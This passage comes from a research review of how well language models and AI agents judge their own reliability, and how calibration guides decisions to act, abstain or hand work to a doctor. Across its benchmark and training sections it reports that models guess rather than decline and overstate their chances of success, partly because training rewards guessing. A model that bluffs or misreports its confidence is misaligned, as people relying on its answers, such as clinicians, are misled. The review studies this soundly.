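Larger models respond more to a stated threshold. According to Moon, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that stated costs affected models' decisions to hand over a case only when the models reasoned at length first.

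Confidence influences whether a model answers or abstains, but the threshold it uses may have little to do with how harmful an error would be. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that, without any stated threshold, Qwen 80B became more likely to abstain than to answer once its confidence fell below 67.5%. That threshold would be right if a wrong answer did about twice as much harm as a correct answer did good. It is far too low for a drug order that can destroy a patient's kidneys. A hospital is safer if ordinary code outside the model applies the threshold to confidence figures that the hospital has checked on its own cases.

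### Errors that cancel out

A forecaster can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about every group of cases. A's figure of 0.7 is 0.2 too low for the easy cases and 0.2 too high for the hard ones, and the two errors cancel. Similarly, the ward agent's errors on patients with failing kidneys didn't show in its 99% success rate.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) found that a predictor's stated confidence could be accurate on average but wrong for identifiable groups of answers, even after it had been corrected topic by topic. Among answers about computer security with a confidence of 70% to 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the model was right 74.7% of the time. But it was right only 50.0% of the time when its written reasoning included several plausible answers, and 90.6% of the time otherwise.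 If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, acting is worthwhile only above 67% confidence, so a user who sees only the confidence acts on all these answers. When the reasoning included several plausible answers, that user loses on average half of what a right answer gains, and would do better not to act.

*Multicalibration* rules out such errors for a chosen list of groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced it as a standard of fairness. They were concerned about lenders who might give everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. Such a figure can be calibrated for the community as a whole while harming the members who would repay. Multicalibration requires, for every group *S* on the list and every stated value *v*, that

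|P(right | confidence = *v*, case in *S*) − *v*| ≤ α,

where α is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, and someone must be able to tell from the data who belongs to each.

A simple procedure achieves this by finding a group and a confidence value with a large gap, replacing the value with the actual success rate for those cases, and repeating until no large gaps remain. Applied to A with "easy" and "hard" on the list, it first lowers the hard cases from 0.7 to 0.5, which improves the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.19. It then raises the easy cases from 0.7 to 0.9, which improves the score to 0.17 and makes A identical to B. Ordinary recalibration could not separate the two groups, because it uses only the stated confidence.

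The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. If every case were its own group, multicalibration would require perfect knowledge of each case's probability, which no small sample can provide. Adding groups to the list requires fairly few extra examples. In the simplest bound that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give (they also prove better ones), the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Small groups require many more examples, because the same bound grows with the sixth power of 1/γ, where γ is the smallest group's share of all cases. This is a problem for medicine, where the patients at greatest risk are often few.

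A longer list of groups also doesn't automatically make the forecasts more accurate. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can help only if they reveal errors that the existing groups hide. On all four of their question sets, groups based on the model's written reasoning lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% compared with topics alone. This works even if the reasoning doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as it is statistically related to the errors.

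### Calibration for a decision

The threshold rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Suppose a skin-cancer system gives an 80% probability that a mark is a harmless mole. Even if it is right in 80% of such cases, a doctor needs to know whether the other 20% are warts or melanomas. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, prove that calibrating the top answer's probability is exactly what a user needs to choose between answering and saying "I don't know" when all errors are equally harmful. Most medical decisions require more than that probability because some errors are worse than others.

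A system could instead calibrate its whole list of probabilities, so that among all cases with the same list, each disease occurs as often as stated. But the number of possible lists grows exponentially with the number of diseases, and so does the data needed to check them. Zhao and colleagues propose *decision calibration*, which concerns only differences that could affect a decision. Let δ be a rule that picks an action from the forecast *p̂*, and let ℓ be the loss from that action. The average loss calculated from the forecasts must equal the average loss that really occurs:

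E[ℓ(predicted outcome, δ(*p̂*))] = E[ℓ(actual outcome, δ(*p̂*))].

The average loss predicted from the forecasts has to match the actual average loss for every loss function in a chosen set and every decision rule that is optimal for one of them. Users whose loss function is in the set are then guaranteed that acting as if the forecasts were true works at least as well on average as any of the other rules, and they know their average loss in advance. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the data required grows only polynomially with the number of actions and diseases. These guarantees apply to averages over many patients, not to any single patient.

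Forecasts of yes-or-no outcomes are fully calibrated exactly when no user who acts on them, whatever their payoffs, could gain by consistently swapping one action for another. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates this classic result. C fails the test because its users would gain 50 by abstaining whenever C's forecast favored acting.

How much can imperfect calibration cost? Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, define *calibration decision loss* (CDL) as the most that recalibration could add to the average payoff, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. They prove that

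ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 ECE.

A given user may lose nothing. In one of their examples, a forecaster gives 40% for events that happen 20% of the time and 60% for events that happen 80% of the time. Its ECE is 0.2, but anyone with a threshold of 50% makes the same choices as they would with the correct figures of 20% and 80%. The upper limit on the loss matters more when errors can cause large losses, because it scales with the range of payoffs. With a gain of 1 for a right answer and a loss of 99 for a wrong one, the range is 100, so even an ECE of 0.01 allows an average loss of up to 2 per case, twice the gain from a right answer.

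A user who knows that an AI system's stated confidence is only roughly calibrated can allow for the error. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) treats a forecast as a set of possible probabilities, which grows as the calibration guarantee weakens. In a simple version, suppose a hospital requires an 80% chance of success and knows that an agent's success rate is within five points of its stated confidence. The hospital would then act only when the agent's stated confidence is above 85%.

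### Dividing decisions between a person and a machine

When an agent on a ward abstains, usually a doctor decides instead. Suppose the doctor is right with probability *q*, her errors cost as much as the agent's, and asking her costs *h*. The agent should then act when *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* exceeds *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L* − *h*, which simplifies to

*p* > *q* − *h*/(*G* + *L*).

If asking the doctor has no downside, whoever is more likely to be right should decide, whatever the stakes. Suppose she is right 85% of the time and asking her reduces the payoff by 0.5. With a gain of *G* = 1 for a correct decision and a loss of *L* = 4 for a wrong one, the agent should act on its own when its chance of being right is above 75%. At higher stakes, the 0.5 matters less, and the threshold rises towards 85%.

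An agent can make a similar comparison partway through a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), an agent updates its estimated chance of success as it works, and passes the task to a stronger model once continuing has a higher expected loss than handing it over. The calibration of this estimate bounds how much worse the agent can do than the best possible policy, and the worst failures come from agents that are confident and wrong.

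The rule also needs an estimate of *q* for each case. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, study the component that makes this estimate and assigns the case to the person or the machine. They prove that a calibrated component assigns cases optimally if and only if it groups them finely enough to separate the cases the person handles better from those the machine handles better.

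Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time for all patients. A doctor is right 95% of the time for transplant patients, who make up a fifth of the total, and 70% of the time for the rest, so her average is 75%. A component that chooses between them using only her average is perfectly calibrated, but it sends every patient to the agent, for an accuracy of 80%. One that recognises transplant patients sends them to the doctor and reaches 83%. It doesn't need to know whether the doctor is 85% or 95% reliable for a particular patient, since she is more reliable than the agent either way.

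The more fine-grained the doctor's expertise is, the more information the component needs about it. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a component that tracked her expertise perfectly might make her unnecessary.

A component that assigns each case to a doctor or an AI agent often can't identify the cases where the doctor would do better, because she sees things that are not in the data. Suppose half the patients with identical records show a sign that she would notice at the bedside. She is always right about those patients and right half the time about the others, so she averages 75%. The agent is right 80% of the time in both groups. A component that uses only the records sends every patient to the agent and gets 80% right. Sending the patients with the sign to the doctor and the rest to the agent would get 90% right, but the component would need the doctor's own information to do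 this, for example by letting her claim cases herself.

Instead of choosing between the two opinions, a decision-maker can combine them, but this can count the same evidence twice. If a doctor and an agent are each 80% reliable and make independent errors, their agreement on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds justifies 94% confidence. If both rely on the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement may justify only 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues used images that 145 people had classified to test a standard combination method that assumes independence. In their tests, the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combined forecasts.

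In practice, people often decide case by case whether to follow an AI. Li and Steyvers tested how much the AI's discrimination, meaning how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, matters in this arrangement. They asked 110 people to judge which of four colours was most common in a three-second animation of moving dots. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could then change their own answer. Each participant worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 rounds.

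| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

An AI that was right only 55% of the time but flagged its errors almost perfectly helped people more than each of three AIs that were right 66% of the time but flagged their errors less well. In Li and Steyvers' mathematical model, this advantage disappears when the person is no better than chance, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time, so only its accuracy matters. Accuracy is also all that matters if a hospital delegates fully and gives the agent no way to abstain.

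The evidence that better calibration improves people's decisions is weaker. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one experiment in which people tended to do better when the AI's confidence was deliberately skewed, and another in which confidence scores helped equally whether or not they were calibrated. One explanation is that people have information of their own. Suppose that when an AI reports 80% confidence, it is right 95% of the time if the doctor finds the case ordinary and 65% of the time if something about the patient worries her. The figure is calibrated on average, but she would trust it too little in ordinary cases and too much in worrying ones. To help her, it would have to be calibrated separately for each level of her own confidence.

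Li and Steyvers also showed participants the correct answer after every round, so people could learn how reliable the AI's confidence was. Doctors often lack this advantage, because they may wait weeks for an outcome or never find out.

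## Do language models know what they do not know?

Researchers can immediately check a language model's answers to factual questions, so these questions are a convenient test of how well models judge their own knowledge.

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model assigned to each option. The larger models were well calibrated when the questions had the right format. Models could also estimate the probability that an answer they had written was true. When the researchers trained models to predict in advance whether they knew an answer, this ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predictions were less well calibrated there.

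Companies that sell access to a language model now often withhold its token probabilities, so users depend on the confidence expressed in its answers. According to *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), training on human ratings, a standard step in turning a text predictor into an assistant, can also distort these probabilities. Most questions people ask are open-ended, so a model that lacks the answer can invent one or decline to respond.

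### A test that allows models to decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measured how often models give wrong answers and how often they admit ignorance. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated process removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The models have no search tools and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

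A second AI model grades the replies. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/(*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

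hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*).

The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right.

In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score of 36 models, at 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64%.

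Models now know far more, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) leaves out questions that had become too easy, keeping 3,000. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% correct and a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, of 67. (Anthropic's system sends questions flagged by its safety filters to another model, so these scores describe the combination.) About 12% of its replies were therefore wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

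This 57% is a calculation, not a published rate, but the same method agrees with a published comparison of two earlier models. For Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) published an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the older questions, which imply a net score of 43.4. Fable 5's accuracy of 65.4% and hallucination rate of 63.6% imply the same net score, and Artificial Analysis reported that the two models' scores were level. Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher than Fable 5's.

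Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have hallucination rates of only 4%. This is a recent change from Gemini 3 Pro, which had a rate of 88% on the older questions, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

### What the contrast means for a user

Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, but most of its answers are right. If we ignore partially correct answers, it answers 91% of the questions and gets about 87% of those right. The questions are hard by design, so it probably makes fewer errors in ordinary use.

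The Gemini 4 models answer fewer questions correctly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so no Gemini 4 model scores above 64. A Gemini 4 model with a hallucination rate of 4% therefore answers at most about 66% of questions correctly. Suppose a cautious model with this rate gets 60% right.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are right |
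|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 87% |
| Cautious model (hypothetical) | 600 | 16 | 384 | 97% |

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer loses as much as a right answer gains, Fable 5.2 scores higher, 670 to 584. The scores are equal when a wrong answer loses about 1.8 times as much as a right one gains. At four times as much, the cautious model scores higher, 536 to 310. On a hospital ward, a pharmacist can look up a drug question the model declined to answer, but a wrong answer may go unnoticed.

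The hallucination rate can mislead when read without the accuracy. A model that declines every question has a rate of zero, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. A model's rate can even rise as it learns more. If Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 90 questions it declined, it would get 880 right and still get 120 wrong. That would be a clear improvement, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100% because every remaining failure would be a wrong answer.

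Nor does the rate measure calibration or discrimination. For those, someone has to ask the model for a number.

### Confidence as a number

ffrench-Constant and colleagues did this with 15 models, all older than today's leaders. Their test, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, in four equal groups:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
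- calculations in which one rounding error gives a plausible wrong answer
- exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*
- "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day

Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that it was right. One human volunteer also answered every question, with internet access and one minute for each. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models scored worse.

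ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores alone are weak evidence for this, since Gemini ties with Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.103. But a more accurate model can get a good Brier score with less insight into its own errors. A fairer comparison is with the score that each would have got by stating its own average accuracy every time, which is accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

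| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude's stated confidence scored 0.079 better than its constant figure, about twice Gemini's improvement of 0.040. The volunteer's scored 0.103 better, a larger improvement than any model's in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence did no better than a constant figure, and Flash-Lite's did much worse. Flash-Lite nearly always stated either about 25% or at least 80%, and its high figures were only weakly related to whether it was right.

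On the unknowable questions, the better models gave 25% as their confidence, the correct figure for pure guessing, but surprisingly they were right considerably more often than that. Their confidence reflected that they didn't know the answers but underestimated how often their guesses would be right. The options may have contained clues, in which case the questions were not entirely unknowable.

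ConfidenceBench is small. One person wrote all the questions, in English, and outsiders can't inspect them. Results from a single volunteer are weak evidence about people in general. Some models also refused to quote copyrighted books, and each refusal counted as a random guess with 25% confidence, so their scores partly reflect their rules on copyright. Confidence is easier to judge on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, because one of the four options is always right.

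### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation, which traces wrong answers to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

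This explains why a model lacks some facts but not why it answers anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute that to the second stage, in which developers tune models to do well on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. Its expected score is 60 if it declines those 40 questions and 64 if it guesses, because any chance of being right makes guessing score better on average than declining. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, guessing would reduce its expected score to 28.

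Jackson and colleagues designed AA-Omniscience's penalty in response to this argument. But a one-point penalty sets the confidence threshold for answering at only 50%, and they have considered halving the penalty, which would lower the threshold to 33%. Other tests still reward guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the company's overall model ranking on accuracy on AA-Omniscience and only 5% on a low hallucination rate. Another 10% comes from a difficult exam that gives no credit for abstaining.

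Some evidence fits the incentive account. Developers now often train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Finlay and colleagues rewarded a 30-billion-parameter model only for right answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but its ECE also rose, from 0.137 to 0.162, and its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, close to chance. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite *AbstentionBench* (2025), which found that training models to reason can make them worse at declining unanswerable questions.

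When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model in the same way, its ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.34 to 0.32, but rose on other subjects, from 0.47 to 0.52. Neither experiment rewarded the model for abstaining or for stating its confidence honestly. The experiments therefore show that rewarding right answers does not produce reliable confidence, but they do not show that it teaches models to bluff. The drop in hallucination rates from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4 shows that a developer can greatly reduce guessing, but Google may have changed much more than how it graded answers.

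### Rewarding honest confidence

If the reward is the problem, developers can change it. A method known as RLCR, by Damani, Puri and colleagues, has the model state a confidence *c* with each answer and pays

reward = *z* − (*c* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score, so the model expects the most reward when *c* equals its true chance of being right, *p*. Its expected reward is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This grows with *p*, so the model still gains by finding better answers. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0 costs nothing, which means that the model can offer a guess as long as it labels it as one.

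Finlay and colleagues compared this reward with their own method, CALIBER, in which a model states its confidence both before and after reasoning. They trained the 30-billion-parameter model only on mathematics but also tested it on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the much harder SimpleQA.

| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
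| None of these | 0.61 | 0.137 | 0.298 | 0.887 |
| Right answers only | 0.53 | 0.162 | 0.418 | 0.942 |
| RLCR | 0.81 | 0.029 | 0.144 | 0.437 |
| CALIBER | 0.80 | 0.022 | 0.111 | 0.399 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the calibration error on mathematics, with accuracy less than two percentage points lower than when training rewarded only right answers. Much of the benefit carried over to TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, training made the model much less overconfident, but its stated confidence was still far too high to act on. It was right only about 5% of the time, and its ECE was still very large, at 0.4.

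Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way reinforcement learning works. A model learns only from the confidence values that it tries, and models start out trying very few. On mathematics problems, three small models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. Wang and colleagues show that training pushes the model towards or away from a confidence value *i* with a strength of

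π*ᵢ*(*uᵢ* − *J*),

where π*ᵢ* is the probability that the model states that value, *uᵢ* is the reward it can expect from doing so, and *J* is its average reward. If a model says "95%" in 99% of cases, the pushes on all the values together have a total size of at most 0.02, even if 95% is badly wrong. After RLCR training, one model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

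Their remedy, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the attempt's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). On a question that the model solves 60% of the time, a right attempt gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. The model is then trained on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns to state the target confidence for all attempts, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones, so that training doesn't reinforce its mistakes.

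Combined with RLCR, CalibSFT cut ECE from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other subjects. AUROC improved less. On mathematics, RLCR alone had already raised it from 0.72 to 0.82, and CalibSFT brought it to 0.86. AUROC had stayed flat in the training run that Wang and colleagues tracked. On the other subjects, it reached only 0.71 with both methods. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model calibrated on mathematics will report lower confidence when it is guessing about a drug.

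## Can AI agents predict whether they will succeed?

If an agent can predict well whether it will succeed at a job, its forecast can help a hospital decide whether the agent should start. The forecast can also help a supervisor decide when to stop a job that is going badly and which finished jobs to check.

### Predicting a whole attempt

A model judging its own answer can look for mistakes in it, but a model predicting success on a long task has to predict what it will do, how its tools will respond, and whether it will notice and repair its own mistakes. Small errors in these predictions compound. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time completes 54% of such tasks, but if it believes its rate is 99%, it expects to complete 82%.

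Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, call the quantity to be estimated P(IS), for "probability that I succeed":

P(IS) = P(an agent built on model *M* succeeds at task *t* | *I*),

where *I* is the information available when someone asks. Before the work, *I* is the task description and perhaps the files. It later grows to include a log of the work so far, and finally the finished product. An ideal forecaster's estimates would improve on average as *I* grows.

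Only the final outcome can show whether an agent's estimate of its chance of success was good. Hathidara (2026) points out in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that many routes can lead to success on a long task, so it is often unclear whether a single step was "correct".

### Coding tasks and contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They told the models that failing after a confident prediction would be a very serious mistake. They also switched off the models' hidden reasoning to keep them from solving a task before making their prediction.

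Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, the models had to act on their predictions. Each model received nine contract offers in a row, one coding task per contract, and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The model could see its earlier contracts and their results. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. They ran all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

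Half the contracts were solvable, so a model that accepts a share *a* of the solvable contracts and a share *b* of the others earns an average of (*a* − *b*)/2 dollars per contract. Accepting every contract earns nothing, and accepting only the solvable ones earns 50 cents. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 80% of the others, which earns an average of 7.5 cents. If it accepts fewer contracts but still ranks them in the same order, it might accept 65% and 35%, which doubles its average profit to 15 cents. No threshold would earn it 50 cents, because its ranking doesn't fully separate the solvable contracts from the others.

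This is roughly how the successful models improved. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of what it was offered, and its profits rose, although its AUROC did not. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned about nothing. All the models still predicted success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. The models that learned had help from the instructions, which told all of them to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence.

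### Bad estimates or bad decisions?

A model could lose money because its estimates are wrong or because it ignores them. To find out which, Barkan and colleagues grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time. For each group, they looked for a confidence threshold above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

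The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At its threshold *p*, a rational model with *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

*p* *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value it places on an amount of money. If its threshold is 70%, gaining a dollar is worth only 0.3/0.7, or 43%, as much to it as avoiding the loss of one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. Their caution should have protected them, since a threshold of 50% maximises average profit, but their estimates were so high that they still accepted too many contracts. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models decided roughly rationally given their estimates, and that the bad estimates caused the poor results.

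The evidence for rationality is weaker than it seems. The equation always produces a *u* that rises with wealth, whatever the threshold, so that part of the test cannot fail. A very low threshold also fits almost any model that accepts nearly everything. And each model gave its estimate and its decision in the same line, which may have made the two more consistent.

The stakes also never changed. Wang and colleagues did vary the penalty for a wrong answer, and models still answered nearly every question. A model can therefore apply a consistent threshold without adjusting it when errors become more harmful. Better estimates would remove one cause of bad decisions in a hospital, but someone would still have to set the threshold.

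### Before, during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten models on longer tasks, using 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent has to fix a reported bug in a real program. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per problem and estimated its chance of success after every call.

The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models worked on a problem, but for most models they did not. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC. But it also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail, and their AUROC ended lower than it started. For several of them, AUROC recovered when they were asked to reflect on the solution they had submitted. The only model that became substantially less overconfident was GPT-4o, the weakest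 of the ten. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

Kaddour and colleagues used 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across four files. One copy of a model did the work and another estimated the first copy's chance of success. Before the work began, the second copy could read the program's files but not run anything. During the work it read the log, and afterwards it reviewed the finished change. In a variant of this review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before estimating.

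The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actual success rate** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three-quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
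| After the work, ordinary review | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, search for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

Confidence fell during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, whereas the Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' experiment became more confident. Differences in setup could explain this, since Kaddour and colleagues used harder problems, and their judge read another copy's log and was asked about signs of confusion.

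The drop in confidence was mostly uninformative because it was about as large on successes as on failures, and for Claude it was slightly larger on successes. A supervisor who stopped jobs when confidence dropped would have stopped many that would have succeeded. The judge's confidence rose again once it saw a finished change, in Claude's case from 17% to 61%.

All three models had a higher AUROC before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though less information was available beforehand. This is weak evidence that early estimates are better at separating successes from failures. None of the three differences is statistically significant, and if there were no real difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the early estimate one time in eight.

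Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the judge from how hard the task is. In one case, a judge estimated a 45% chance of success before the agent started work, because the agent would need to know the exact name of a setting in the Chromium browser. After seeing a tidy solution, the judge estimated 82%, but the solution failed.

### Lowering confidence and improving discrimination

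Asking agents to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points compared with an ordinary review. It also cut the share of failed tasks given at least 70% confidence from 72% to 45%, but raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52.

Searching for bugs can lower a judge's confidence in all the work, good or bad. This adds nothing, because anyone with a record of past results could lower the figures just as well. But if the search finds real faults, it can lower confidence mainly where the work is bad. That makes the judge better at telling good work from bad, which adjusting the figures afterwards can't do.

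For GPT, the search for bugs only made the judge gloomier. It lowered confidence by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures. A standard recalibration method called Platt scaling did much better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. Platt scaling replaces a stated confidence *s* with

1/(1 + e^−(*As* + *B*)),

and chooses *A* and *B* to fit known outcomes. As long as *A* is positive, the tasks stay in the same order, so the AUROC does not change. The recalibrated GPT judge is honest about its average success rate but still barely knows which tasks succeeded.

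Searching for bugs seems to have given Gemini and Claude useful information. Claude's confidence fell by 16 points on failures and 8 on successes, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a sensible-looking one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the missing item, and the fix failed. But the sample had so few successes that the differences for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance.

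Asking several models is not a reliable substitute. Before work began, all three models' estimates of the chance of success fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Training can improve a model's ability to distinguish attempts that will succeed from those that will fail. Hathidara trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state its confidence at every step and rewarded it according to whether the whole attempt succeeded. On recorded attempts at three kinds of task, including a simulated shopping site, its AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

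Part of this gain is less useful than it looks, because a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the model's output had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86. It beat the trained model on two of the three kinds of task. After Hathidara removed the influence of these two factors, the trained model's AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained model's was close to chance.

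When Hathidara trained the agent on its own live attempts at household tasks in a text simulation, its expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Such an agent could help a hospital decide which jobs to delegate to it, but would be less help in deciding when to interrupt a job already under way.

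Other information may also improve these predictions. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted small models' success more accurately from the models' activations than from their visible output. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents overestimated their scores less when they had more information about the task, especially about the protocol.

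### Has the pattern changed in newer models?

Newer open models are still overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested the large model GLM-5.2 and two small ones on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Each model estimated its chance of success from the task description alone, and the study compared this estimate with the model's success rate over as many as 32 attempts. The table covers the easier of two sets of tasks. Its last column is the Brier score each model would have got by always stating its true average success rate.

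| | Success rate | Overconfidence | Brier score | Score from always stating its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

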